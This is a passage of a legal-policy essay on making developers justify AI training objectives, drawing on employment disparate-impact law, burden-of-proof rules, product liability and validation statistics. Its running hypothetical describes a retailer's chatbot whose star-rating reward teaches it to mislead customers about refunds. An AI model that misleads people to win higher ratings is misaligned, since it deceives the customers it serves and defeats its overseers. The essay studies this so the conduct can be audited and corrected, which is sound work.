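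| Law | Applies from | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | 2 August 2025 | Stated objective of general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Stated objective of high-risk systems |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety policies and incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety policies and incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Safety policies and incidents, with outside audits |

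The European wording covers the stated objective, meaning what a developer designed a model to optimise for. A developer might try to satisfy it with a sentence about helpful and accurate answers. Even a precise formula would not have revealed the fault in the retailer's accuracy checker. The requirement to give a rationale is more promising, because it obliges the developer to write down, before anyone complains, why it chose the objective. But the documentation goes to a regulator, and the misled customer has no right to see it.

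The American laws help her even less. An outside auditor in Illinois may come across reward documentation while checking a developer's safety practices, but these laws address much more serious dangers than a chatbot that hints at refunds. They also apply only to the largest developers, so they don't cover the retailer.

### When the records are missing

A duty to disclose records is of little use if the developer never kept them. The Uniform Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations, address this problem for hiring tests. Under the guidelines, employers should keep records of how their tests affect each group. If an employer has not done so, and has fewer members of a group in the job than the relevant labour market would suggest, federal agencies may, but need not, infer that its selection process has an adverse impact. This provision would disappear from the regulations if the agencies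 rescinded the guidelines.

The inference helps to prove harm. The guidelines don't need a similar inference for missing evidence of validity, because an employer without that evidence loses anyway, as Duke Power did.

The hardest thing for a complainant to prove about an AI objective is that the reward caused the harm. A parallel rule could let the auditor presume that the reward contributed to the harm when complainants have shown that a chatbot does more harm than a feasible alternative and the developer cannot produce its reward records. These records would include the formula and weights, the code, each version of the reward models and the ratings behind them. The developer could rebut the presumption by retraining the model without the suspect reward. The presumption would require proven harm, as the guidelines require underrepresentation, so missing records alone would not be enough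 to trigger it.

Missing records may be weak evidence of a bad reward. They suggest one only if developers with bad rewards lose their records more often than developers with good ones, and both may keep poor records. The better argument for a rule that infers a bad reward from missing records is that it gives developers a reason to keep them. That argument supports applying the rule only to systems trained after the duty to keep records takes effect.

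The rule also has to make keeping records the better choice for a developer with something to hide. If the records would prove that the star reward caused the harm, and deleting them would only create a presumption that the developer can contest, the developer would do better to delete them. The auditor should therefore be able to treat the causal link as proven if the developer deletes reward records after complaints begin.

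Retailers that rent their chatbots are a harder case because they never had the records, so a presumption against them seems unfair. But exempting deployers that rent would give every deployer a reason to rent. One solution is to apply the presumption unless the supplier produces the records, which would encourage retailers to demand access in their contracts. A small shop can't demand much from a large AI company, however, so the duty to keep records would have to apply directly to the developer.

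No such presumption should apply to the learned objective, since a developer cannot record what it doesn't know. But the developer can keep copies of the model from each stage of training, so that auditors can test them later with better tools.

### Trade secrets and confidential access

Developers will object that their rewards are trade secrets. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making AI companies less open about their data and designs. Outside researchers can often only query a finished product, while the company's staff may see its internals and training process.

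Kim and Eisler treat trade-secret objections as a secondary obstacle, since most algorithmic discrimination goes undetected. Their proposed audit right avoids those objections by covering only aggregate results. That compromise does not work for an audit of the objective, because the reward may be what the developer wants to keep secret.

The objection is stronger for some parts of the reward than for others. A competitor would gain little from learning that the retailer's chatbot was trained on star ratings, so the developer could publish that fact. The reward model is more valuable, because it condenses a large collection of ratings that a competitor would otherwise have to gather for itself.

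An auditor with a duty of confidentiality could test the reward model without publishing it. The auditor would use it to score pairs of replies on the developer's computers and report only which reply in each pair scored higher. In the refund example, this would show that the misleading reply scored higher than the honest one, without revealing the model's weights or code. Someone with the scores of enough replies could train an imitation of the reward model, so the developer could reasonably insist that the raw scores stay on its premises.

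The customer would then have to rely on an auditor whose work she cannot fully check. If the developer chose and paid the auditor, she would have good reason to doubt the result. A regulator could appoint the auditor instead, and the customer's own expert could write some of the test questions. Such an audit would cost far more than one furniture refund, so it makes sense only for a regulator or for many customers complaining together.

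## Who must prove what, and how strong the justification must be

Suppose a regulator's auditor has had the furniture retailer's chatbot retrained without the star reward and found that the reward increases the number of misled customers. The retailer replies that star ratings also teach the chatbot to solve problems, and the evidence for that is mixed. Whether the retailer must drop the reward depends on which side loses when the evidence is balanced, how confident the auditor must be, and what the retailer must prove. Since *Griggs*, employment law has twice changed which side loses a tie, and the Justice Department is now trying to reduce what employers must prove.

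### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. A party with the burden of production must put forward some evidence on a point. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the judge or jury, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In most civil cases, that party must show that the point is more likely true than not.

In *Griggs*, Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had placed on the employer "the burden of showing" that a requirement was related to the job. He did not specify whether he meant the burden of producing evidence or the burden of persuasion, and lower courts generally took it to be persuasion. In *Wards Cove*, the 1989 cannery case, five of the nine justices held instead that an employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and that the workers then had to persuade the court that it failed. Justice Byron White,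 writing for the majority, conceded that some earlier decisions could be read differently, but pointed out that plaintiffs ordinarily carry the burden of persuasion in civil suits. Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that business necessity is a defence, and that a party ordinarily has to prove a defence it raises.

Congress sided with Stevens in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the amended Title VII, an employer must "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related, which the statute defines as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion.

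Suppose an employer's hiring test excludes far more women than men. Two equally good studies compared test scores with later work, and high scorers did better work at one plant but not at the other. The judge concludes that the test is as likely to be job-related as not. On this evidence, the employer loses under *Griggs*, as lower courts read it. It wins under *Wards Cove*, because it has produced a study and the workers have not persuaded the judge. It loses again under the 1991 Act.

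| Evidence that the test is job-related | *Griggs* (1971) | *Wards Cove* (1989) | 1991 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Workers win | Workers win | Workers win |
| Evenly balanced | Workers win | Employer wins | Workers win |
| Favours the employer | Employer wins | Employer wins | Employer wins |

The table covers only the second step, so the workers could still win in the last row by identifying a less harmful alternative.

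Exact ties are rare, but the rule for ties also determines who pays for the research. Under *Wards Cove*, an employer could offer a supervisor's testimony that the test was useful and leave the workers to commission a study showing that it wasn't. Under the same rule, the retailer in the chatbot case could file an engineer's statement that ratings reflect satisfaction. Its customers would then have to prove that they don't, using conversations that only the retailer and its developer possess. The 1991 rule instead requires the side that holds the data to do the research.

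### How confident the auditor should be

An auditor who is 40% sure that an objective is unjustified may still do better to have it withdrawn, if leaving a bad objective in place would do much more damage than removing a good one. Let *p* be the probability that the objective is unjustified, *A* the cost of withdrawing a sound objective and *B* the cost of keeping an unsound one. Keeping it has an expected cost of *pB*. Withdrawing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. Withdrawal is therefore the cheaper choice when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or

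*p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the ordinary civil standard. The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this kind of reasoning to trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). For example, a juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

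Suppose the retailer's chatbot handles 100,000 refund conversations a year. The star reward misleads an extra 27 customers per thousand, or 2,700 a year, and each loses an average of $20 in money and wasted time. If the ratings do nothing to help solve problems, keeping them costs $54,000 a year. If they help enough that the benefit exceeds this harm, dropping them might cost a net $18,000 a year. In units of $18,000, *A* = 1 and *B* = 3, so the threshold is 1/4. The auditor should have the reward withdrawn once the probability that it is unjustified exceeds 25%, which means the retailer has to make the auditor at least 75% sure that the reward is sound.

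Both costs are estimates, and each side has a reason to exaggerate one of them. Doubling *A* would raise the threshold to 0.4, while doubling *B* would lower it to about 0.14. The retailer would bear much of *A*, and its customers nearly all of *B*. The formula gives equal weight to a dollar lost by either, which a regulator may reasonably refuse to do when the harm is an injury.

This threshold is separate from the rule for who loses when there is no evidence. To use the formula, the auditor needs a value for *p*, and without evidence about this reward, the auditor can only guess from rewards in general. If the auditor thinks that one in five such rewards is unjustified, *p* is 0.2 and the retailer keeps the reward. Under the 1991 rule, the reward would have to be removed because the retailer has proved nothing. A legislature could also require complainants to bring the evidence but to establish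 only a 25% probability that the reward is unjustified.

An auditor may also learn something from a retailer's silence. Suppose half of all retailers test their rewards and publish the result only if the reward passes. A sound reward passes 90% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. Then 55% of sound rewards and 90% of unsound ones have no published pass. If *p* starts at 0.2, the absence of a published pass raises it to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.55), or about 0.29, which is just over the threshold.

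These figures are invented, and with slightly different ones silence would not be enough. A stronger argument for ruling against the deployer when evidence is missing is that a retailer that doubts its reward is better off not testing it if untested rewards stay in place.

### What counts as business necessity

The burden of persuasion matters less if the standard is easy to meet. Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity". Congress declared in the 1991 Act that it was codifying the concepts the Supreme Court had used in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*, but those decisions do not agree with one another.

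The Supreme Court has required stronger justification in some cases than in others. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), it rejected an employer's validation study as inadequate and gave weight to the EEOC's guidelines on validation. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a case about height and weight minimums for Alabama prison guards, it required a practice to be necessary to safe and efficient job performance. But in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), it accepted a refusal to employ people taking methadone, even for jobs where safety was not at stake, because the rule served the authority's general goals of safety and efficiency.

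*Wards Cove* set a middle standard. An employer needed more than a flimsy justification, and the practice had to serve its legitimate goals "in a significant way", but the practice did not have to be essential.

Lower courts have sometimes been much stricter. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court considered a rule requiring applicants to Philadelphia's transit police to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 12% of women passed, against almost 60% of men. The court held that the cutoff had to measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully, so showing that faster officers were better officers was not enough. Three years later the same court found that the cutoff met this standard, after the trial judge had credited evidence that applicants who failed the run did far worse on the physical tasks of the job.

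At the lenient end, an employer needs only a rational purpose. Given the two conflicting plant studies, the probability that the test predicts good work is 50%, but the probability that a reasonable employer could think it useful is close to 100%, since one respectable study supports it. An employer with the full burden of persuasion would therefore lose if it had to prove that the test predicts good work, but would win easily if it only had to prove a rational purpose. The retailer would also win under the rational-purpose standard, because it is rational to suppose that satisfied customers give more stars.

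### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, adopted the lenient reading on June 9, 2026, in reply to a request from the EEOC's chair. It starts from the premise that the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race or pressuring private employers to do so. The Office argues that disparate-impact liability creates this pressure, because an employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal results can avoid one by changing the results.

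Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held this unlawful because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost such a suit. Justice Antonin Scalia, concurring alone, suggested that disparate impact might survive constitutional challenge as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel bases its reading of Title VII on that suggestion and on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which narrowed liability under the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intent.

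The opinion then sets three limits that the Office considers necessary to keep Title VII constitutional. An employer's defence succeeds if the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Workers must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, and must allege facts that make this plausible when they file suit. They must also prove that an available alternative would have less disparate impact and work equally well, with cost taken into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

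The limit on the employer's defence would have the largest effect. Officially, the employer would still have to demonstrate business necessity, but the Office treats common requirements as "presumptively job-related" and would impose liability only for those with "no plausible job-relatedness". Its list of presumptively acceptable requirements includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation, the two requirements that Duke Power lost the case over. The company's argument that its business was growing more complex would probably have met this standard without any study. The Office reconciles its view with *Griggs* by pointing to a serious risk that Duke Power had discriminated on purpose. That is a fair reading of the company's history, but Burger's opinion did not depend on intent.

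The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the documentation required by the Uniform Guidelines, which label certain items "essential" and treat a study that omits one without good reason as incomplete. The Office counts 34 such items for studies that correlate scores with job performance, 19 for studies showing that a test samples the work itself, and 25 for studies showing that it measures a trait the work requires. These are alternative methods, so an employer that relies on one does not have to document all 78 items. The items include a full description of the performance measures, averages and standard deviations for the scores, and any statistical corrections. Anyone who carried out the study properly would already have most of this, but a small employer would have to hire a specialist to produce it. The Office argues that this cost discourages employers from experimenting with hiring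 and tempts them to adjust results by race instead.

### How defenders reply

The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that former EEOC officials, including Burrows, published on July 1, 2026. They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 its text has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the opinion relies on Scalia's solo concurrence and omits how the *Ricci* majority reconciled the two parts of the statute. In their view, *Callais*, a case about drawing congressional districts by race, has little bearing on employment. They add that the Justice Department offers no evidence that the established reading pushes employers into race-based decisions.

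The lack of evidence is a weakness in the opinion because its constitutional argument depends on how employers behave. In *Ricci*, one city discarded exam results, but the case does not show how often employers do this or whether a lighter burden of justification would stop them. An employer with a sound validation study has a defence, so it has less reason to interfere with the results. The pressure to do so is greatest on employers that have no study because of the cost. Cheaper studies would relieve that pressure. Dropping the requirement would too, but it would also protect tests that don't work.

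Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance", as quoted in JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). But a requirement with a merely rational purpose may have nothing to do with performance, and an employer would find out through a validation study. National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) credits the existing rule with making employers more rigorous about their selection criteria. This is an advocacy group's assessment and cites no measurements, but it fits employers' incentives under the rule.

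The former officials call disparate-impact protection "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decision systems. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they also argue that the opinion seems designed to let employers use screening tools without validating them. Under a rational-purpose standard, a hiring tool's vendor could defend almost any prediction target. For example, the vendor could defend predicting performance reviews because employers rationally want employees who will get good ones, even if the reviews mostly reflect which employees a manager likes.

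### Objections that apply beyond race

The constitutional objection does not apply to a chatbot that misleads everybody equally, because a retailer that changes the chatbot's reward to mislead fewer customers has not sorted anyone by race. The Office of Legal Counsel makes a similar distinction in a footnote that sets aside disparate-impact claims about age, because courts treat age classifications with less suspicion than racial ones. The objection applies in full to an AI hiring tool that rejects more Black applicants than white ones.

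The case for a lenient standard also weakens. Under the Office's theory, disparate impact is a way to detect hidden intent, so a plausible business reason ends the inquiry by supplying an innocent explanation. The retailer is accused of misleading its customers, not of intending to, so an innocent explanation does not answer the complaint. The standard for such harms should therefore concern how well the objective works.

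The objection about cost applies equally to AI audits. A furniture shop can no more easily document 34 items than a small employer can, and it may know even less about its chatbot than an employer knows about a test. The developer could study the reward once and give the results to all its customers, although each customer would still have to check that its use resembled the one studied. The requirement could also vary with the stakes. A few pages might be enough for a chatbot that discusses sofas, but one that advises on medicines would need a full study.

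The Office also wants employers to have latitude in defining their business goals. A retailer deserves some of that latitude, and may decide that its chatbot should be brief, or should sell cushions, without proving to an auditor that these aims are worthy. But if the retailer could define its goal as high ratings, the star reward would serve that goal perfectly, leaving nothing to justify. Duke Power's expert did much the same thing when he checked the tests against the diploma. It is therefore safe to let a company choose its own goal only if that goal is something other than the score.

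### The legal position in December 2026

The Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and lawyers differ on which agencies it does bind. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only on the EEOC, which requested it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies. The broader description is closer to practice, because executive agencies customarily follow such opinions and the federal personnel office has already acted on this one.

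Federal enforcement had largely stopped before the opinion appeared. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC told its field offices in September 2025 to close every investigation based only on disparate impact by the end of that month. It sent complainants letters allowing them to sue on their own, and one complainant sued the EEOC in October over the closure. The agency has also cut the jobs of many of the statisticians and labour economists it would need to investigate an algorithm.

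The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, has also given up disparate-impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports two reasons: such cases exceed the agency's authority, and they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. In October 2026 the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat arrest and conviction records.

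The Uniform Guidelines are still in force, though barely. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* dates the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) rule to July 31 and expects it to have little effect on private employers. OPM kept its requirement that federal hiring practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis. Oddly, federal agencies must still be able to connect their tests to the work, while the Justice Department would excuse private employers from doing much more than stating a purpose.

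Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The agency does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. On June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of their record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

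Private disparate-impact suits continue, and Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) expects litigants to use the Justice Department's arguments to challenge this liability in court. Legal scholars and lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) regard the department's opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. Overturning *Griggs* alone would not end disparate-impact liability, because Congress put the rule into the statute in 1991. The Court would have to hold that part of the statute unconstitutional or read it very narrowly.

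Economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients were asking for broad audits in recent years. Stefanie Camfield, a compliance lawyer, has warned employers that courts are unlikely to hear many disputes over current practices until after President Trump's term, when enforcement priorities may have changed. A company that stops testing its hiring tool now might have to defend it years later without data from this period.

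California's employment regulations require an employer to prove that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary to the safe and efficient operation of the business and effectively serves its purpose. The practice can still be unlawful if an alternative would serve the purpose equally well with less disparate impact. Since October 2025, these regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, adopted in December 2025, follow the same three steps and also cover automated hiring tools.

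Not every state law on AI in employment has this structure. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that four states have enacted rules since the EEOC took down its AI guidance in January 2025. Illinois, for instance, prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but its AI provision does not expressly include a business-necessity defence.

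### When a product's design causes injury

Product liability law offers a better precedent for harms that fall on everyone alike, because it requires no comparison between groups.

*Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) arose from an accident with a high-lift loader, a machine for raising building materials. Ray Barker was lifting lumber on uneven ground when the load began to shift. He jumped off the loader, and a falling piece of lumber struck him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising outriggers, a seat belt and a roll bar. The jury found for the companies he had sued, but the California Supreme Court reversed the verdict because the trial judge had defined "defect" too narrowly for the jury.

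Under *Barker*, an injured person can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the person can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The jury may consider factors including the seriousness and likelihood of the danger and the feasibility, cost, and disadvantages of a safer design. The maker carries the burden of persuasion as well as production because, the court reasoned, the maker has most of the evidence about feasibility and cost.

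The same reason applies to a reward function, because the developer knows which other reward functions it tried. Unlike the reasoning in *Griggs*, this reason does not depend on a history of discrimination.

*Barker* also requires a different justification. A hiring test passes the second step of the employment rule if it is sufficiently related to the job, even when it excludes many people. Under *Barker*, a loader that lifts lumber very well can still fail, because the maker has to weigh its usefulness against the injuries. The retailer would have to show that the star reward's benefits exceed the harm of misleading an extra 27 customers per thousand, not just that ratings have some connection with solved problems. This comparison is closer to the decision rule, which depends on how harmful it is to be wrong in each direction.

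The rule has limited reach. Many other US states require the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, so the maker can win without presenting any evidence. American courts also disagree about when software is a product. Design-defect law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so it generally wouldn't help a customer who lost $20 on a sofa.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 takes a different approach. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but can use several presumptions to do so.

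A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

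The provision most relevant to AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, mention AI systems as an example and indicate that a claimant should not have to explain how the system works to show that proof is difficult.

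This would help a complainant who can show that a chatbot injured her but can't retrain it to isolate the cause. But it would not by itself make the manufacturer justify the reward, because a product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A developer might rebut the presumption by showing that the chatbot met that expectation, without explaining why it trained on star ratings. The directive also covers only individuals, and only death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally. Dependence on a chatbot that led to a diagnosed illness might therefore qualify, but a refund that never came would not.

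### Requiring justification before deployment

All of these systems apply only after someone has suffered harm. *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, instead proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems obtain a licence before deployment. To get one, a developer would have to prove that its system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its use and open to correction. It would also have to show that the system's purposes are legitimate, which is the requirement closest to justifying an objective. Malgieri and Pasquale regard the EU AI Act, still a proposal when they wrote, as a first attempt at such a regime that needs a wider scope and a more public process of justification.

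A licence requires the developer to explain why it chose a reward without a complainant first having to discover that the reward caused an injury, which is the complainant's hardest task. The developer also writes its explanation before it knows which complaints will follow, so it has less opportunity to invent a rationale that fits them. And if a harm is severe or irreversible, preventing it is much better than ruling on it afterwards.

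The disadvantage is that every system in the licensed category has to go through the process, even those that would never have hurt anyone. Suppose 5% of chatbots like the retailer's have an unsound reward, a review catches 60% of those, and an unsound reward costs customers $54,000 a year. A review then prevents an average of $1,620 of harm in the first year (0.05 × 0.6 × $54,000), which would not pay for many hours of an expert's time. If an unsound objective in a medical system would cost $50 million, the same calculation gives $1.5 million. Malgieri and Pasquale's restriction to high-risk uses is therefore essential to the proposal.

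Licensing also makes missing evidence a bigger problem. After a complaint, an auditor can examine thousands of real conversations, but a developer applying for a licence may have only tests and a small trial. If the regulator must refuse a licence whenever the evidence is evenly balanced or absent, some useful systems will never reach the customers whose experience could have justified them. A regulator could instead grant a temporary licence for a limited number of users and require the developer to collect the missing evidence before expanding. The developer would still bear the burden of persuasion but would have a way to meet it.

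## Testing whether an objective tracks its intended outcome

If the furniture retailer has to justify its star reward, it needs evidence that replies with high predicted ratings tend to solve customers' problems. Employers have long needed similar evidence about hiring tests, and test psychologists developed the criterion-related validation study to supply it. The criterion is the outcome measure they check a test against, such as a machine operator's recorded error rate. The correlation between test scores and the criterion is called the validity coefficient.

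The Uniform Guidelines describe how to conduct such a study. An employer needs one only if its test has an adverse impact, as the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* confirms. For some tests, the employer can instead show that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for typists. It cannot do this for tests of constructs such as intelligence, common sense or judgement. By analogy, a developer who says that a reward model measures helpfulness should have to compare the model's scores with an outcome.

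### The steps of a validation study

Suppose Duke Power had studied whether the Wonderlic picks out good boiler operators. Under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company would go through roughly these steps:

1. Analyse the job to find out what boiler operators do and which duties matter most.
2. Choose an outcome measure that reflects those duties. The company can use error rates, output or absences without a full job analysis if it can show that they matter. It can use supervisors' ratings if a study of the job supports them, the supervisors have careful instructions, and test scores do not influence the ratings.
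3. Test a sample of people who resemble the likely applicants. In a predictive study, the company tests applicants and waits to see how those it hires perform. In a concurrent study, it tests current operators and compares their scores with their present work. This is faster, but current operators may have learned on the job some of what the test measures.
4. Calculate the correlation between the test scores *x* and the outcomes *y*, *r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²], where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. It is 1 if the outcomes rise in a straight line with the scores and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
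5. Check that the correlation is statistically significant at the 0.05 (5%) level.
6. Guard against lucky results, for instance by cross-validation, which means repeating the check on people whose data played no part in choosing the test.

The last step matters when an employer has tried many tests. If a company gave 20 useless tests to 50 operators, the best one would on average show a correlation of about 0.27 with performance, close to the 0.28 needed for significance. With a new group of operators, that test's correlation would probably fall to around zero.

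### Albemarle Paper v. Moody

The Supreme Court rejected a study of this kind in *Albemarle*, three years before the agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines. Albemarle ran a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. Workers had to pass the Wonderlic and the Beta, a nonverbal intelligence test, to get into its skilled jobs, and Black employees sued.

Four months before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a concurrent study, which mill officials carried out without his supervision. They chose ten groups of jobs, mostly near the top of the mill's promotion ladders. Supervisors compared the workers in each group two at a time and decided which did the better job. The psychologist correlated these judgements with the test scores, found some significant results, and persuaded the trial judge.

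He did not persuade the Supreme Court. Justice Potter Stewart's majority opinion pointed out that the Beta correlated significantly in only three of the eight promotion ladders. The two forms of the Wonderlic should have been interchangeable, but in four job groups one form correlated significantly and the other did not. Albemarle could not extend the significant results to other jobs, because nobody had analysed what skills the jobs required.

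The Court also found the supervisors' standard too vague to show what each supervisor was rating. One might have valued speed and another care. It also faulted the study for covering experienced white workers in senior jobs, when the applicants who took the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white. In a footnote, the Court added that judges should look very carefully at a study that an interested party controls shortly before trial.

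Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but worried that rigid use of the EEOC's guidelines would make studies impossibly expensive. Expense does not excuse much of what went wrong at Albemarle, since telling the supervisors what "better" meant would have cost little.

### Why a significant correlation may mean little

Albemarle's study was patchy partly because its job groups were small. In a very large study, almost any correlation is significant. The usual test converts a correlation *r* from *n* people into

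*t* = *r*√(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²),

and, as with *z*, a value above about 2 counts as significant in large samples. With *r* = 0.05 and 10,000 people, *t* is about 5, so chance is a very poor explanation. But *r*² is 0.0025, so the scores account for only 0.25% of the variance in performance. If an employer picked two applicants at random and hired the one with the higher score, it would get the better worker about 51.6% of the time, assuming scores and performance follow the normal distribution. A coin toss would do nearly as well.

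By contrast, a test with a correlation of 0.30 would identify the better worker about 60% of the time, but in a study of 30 people its *t* would be only about 1.7, which is not significant. A small employer could therefore fail to justify a useful test, while a large employer could justify a nearly useless one. The guidelines partly address this. They set no minimum correlation, but they call for close review when a test with a large adverse impact has a low correlation in a large sample. They also encourage small employers to pool their studies.

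Close review would be much more important for AI, because a company with a million rated conversations could report a statistically significant correlation of just 0.002. An auditor should ask for the size of the correlation and its margin of error, and treat statistical significance as a minimum requirement.

### Correcting for people the employer never hired

Validation studies can also make a test look worse than it is. If an employer hires only high scorers, its employees' scores lie close together, and differences in their work will have more to do with other things. The correlation among employees is then lower than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction and estimate the correlation among applicants with the formula

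*r*_c = *ru* / √[1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)],

where *u* is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. If *r* = 0.25 and *u* = 1.5, the corrected correlation is about 0.36. The formula assumes that the relationship between scores and work is the same straight line for the people the employer rejected, which nobody has observed.

The result also depends heavily on *u*. With *u* = 1.1, the same correlation of 0.25 rises to only 0.27. Paul Sackett and three colleagues showed in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that earlier reviewers had often taken a value of *u* from predictive studies and applied it to concurrent ones. But most employees in concurrent studies got their jobs without taking the test in question, so their scores had usually lost little of their range. Without these corrections, the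 average validity of general mental ability tests fell from the accepted 0.51 to 0.31, and that of structured interviews from 0.51 to 0.42. Other psychologists have replied that Sackett and his colleagues now correct too little.

An auditor should ask for the uncorrected correlation as well as the corrected one, and for the data behind *u*, because a correction can increase a correlation by nearly half without any new observations.

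### The same study for a reward model

The retailer's version of a job analysis would be a list of what customers use the chatbot for, such as deliveries, assembly, complaints and refunds, with a note of where a bad answer does most damage. For the outcome measure, it could have staff judge whether each reply solved the problem, or record whether the customer had to get in touch again within two weeks. (Whether either of these is the right outcome is a separate and harder question.)

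The sample should come from the chatbot's real conversations. The retailer might draw 1,000 at random, including unrated ones, since customers who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The reward model then predicts a rating for each reply, and the staff judge the replies without seeing the predictions.

At least two people should judge each reply, and the retailer should report how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. Two judges who each mark 90% of replies at random as solving the problem would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 85% would therefore be only a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may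 not hold for the whole field.

The retailer should then calculate the correlation for each kind of conversation as well as for all conversations combined. The invented results below show why.

| Conversations | Solved, high predicted rating | Solved, low predicted rating | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | −0.41 |
| Everything else | 405 of 450 | 225 of 450 | 0.44 |
| All | 415 of 500 | 255 of 500 | 0.34 |

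The overall correlation of 0.34 is highly significant and higher than Sackett's figure for mental ability tests. But in refund conversations, a high predicted rating is a bad sign. The retailer would have validated its reward for every use except the one that drew the complaint. Similarly, Albemarle validated the Beta test for only some promotion ladders but required it for all of them.

Even the separate correlations could be misleading, because some questions are easier than others. A customer who asks when a sofa will arrive is likely to get an answer and leave five stars however the chatbot words its reply. Easy questions raise the correlation across conversations, but training favours some replies over others *to the same message*. The retailer should therefore generate several replies to each message, have the judges assess all of them, and check whether the better replies get higher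 scores. Each customer receives only one reply, so the retailer can't make this comparison using repeat contacts unless it picks at random which reply to send.

Finally, the study must use conversations that the developer did not use to train the reward model or to choose among versions of it. Otherwise, the best of 20 versions may look good by chance, just as the best of 20 useless tests may.

### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the result of training?

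Developers seldom publish a study like this. They more often report a reward model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with replies that people or other models have marked as better or worse. The score is useful evidence only if reward models with higher scores produce better systems, and researchers have tested this directly.

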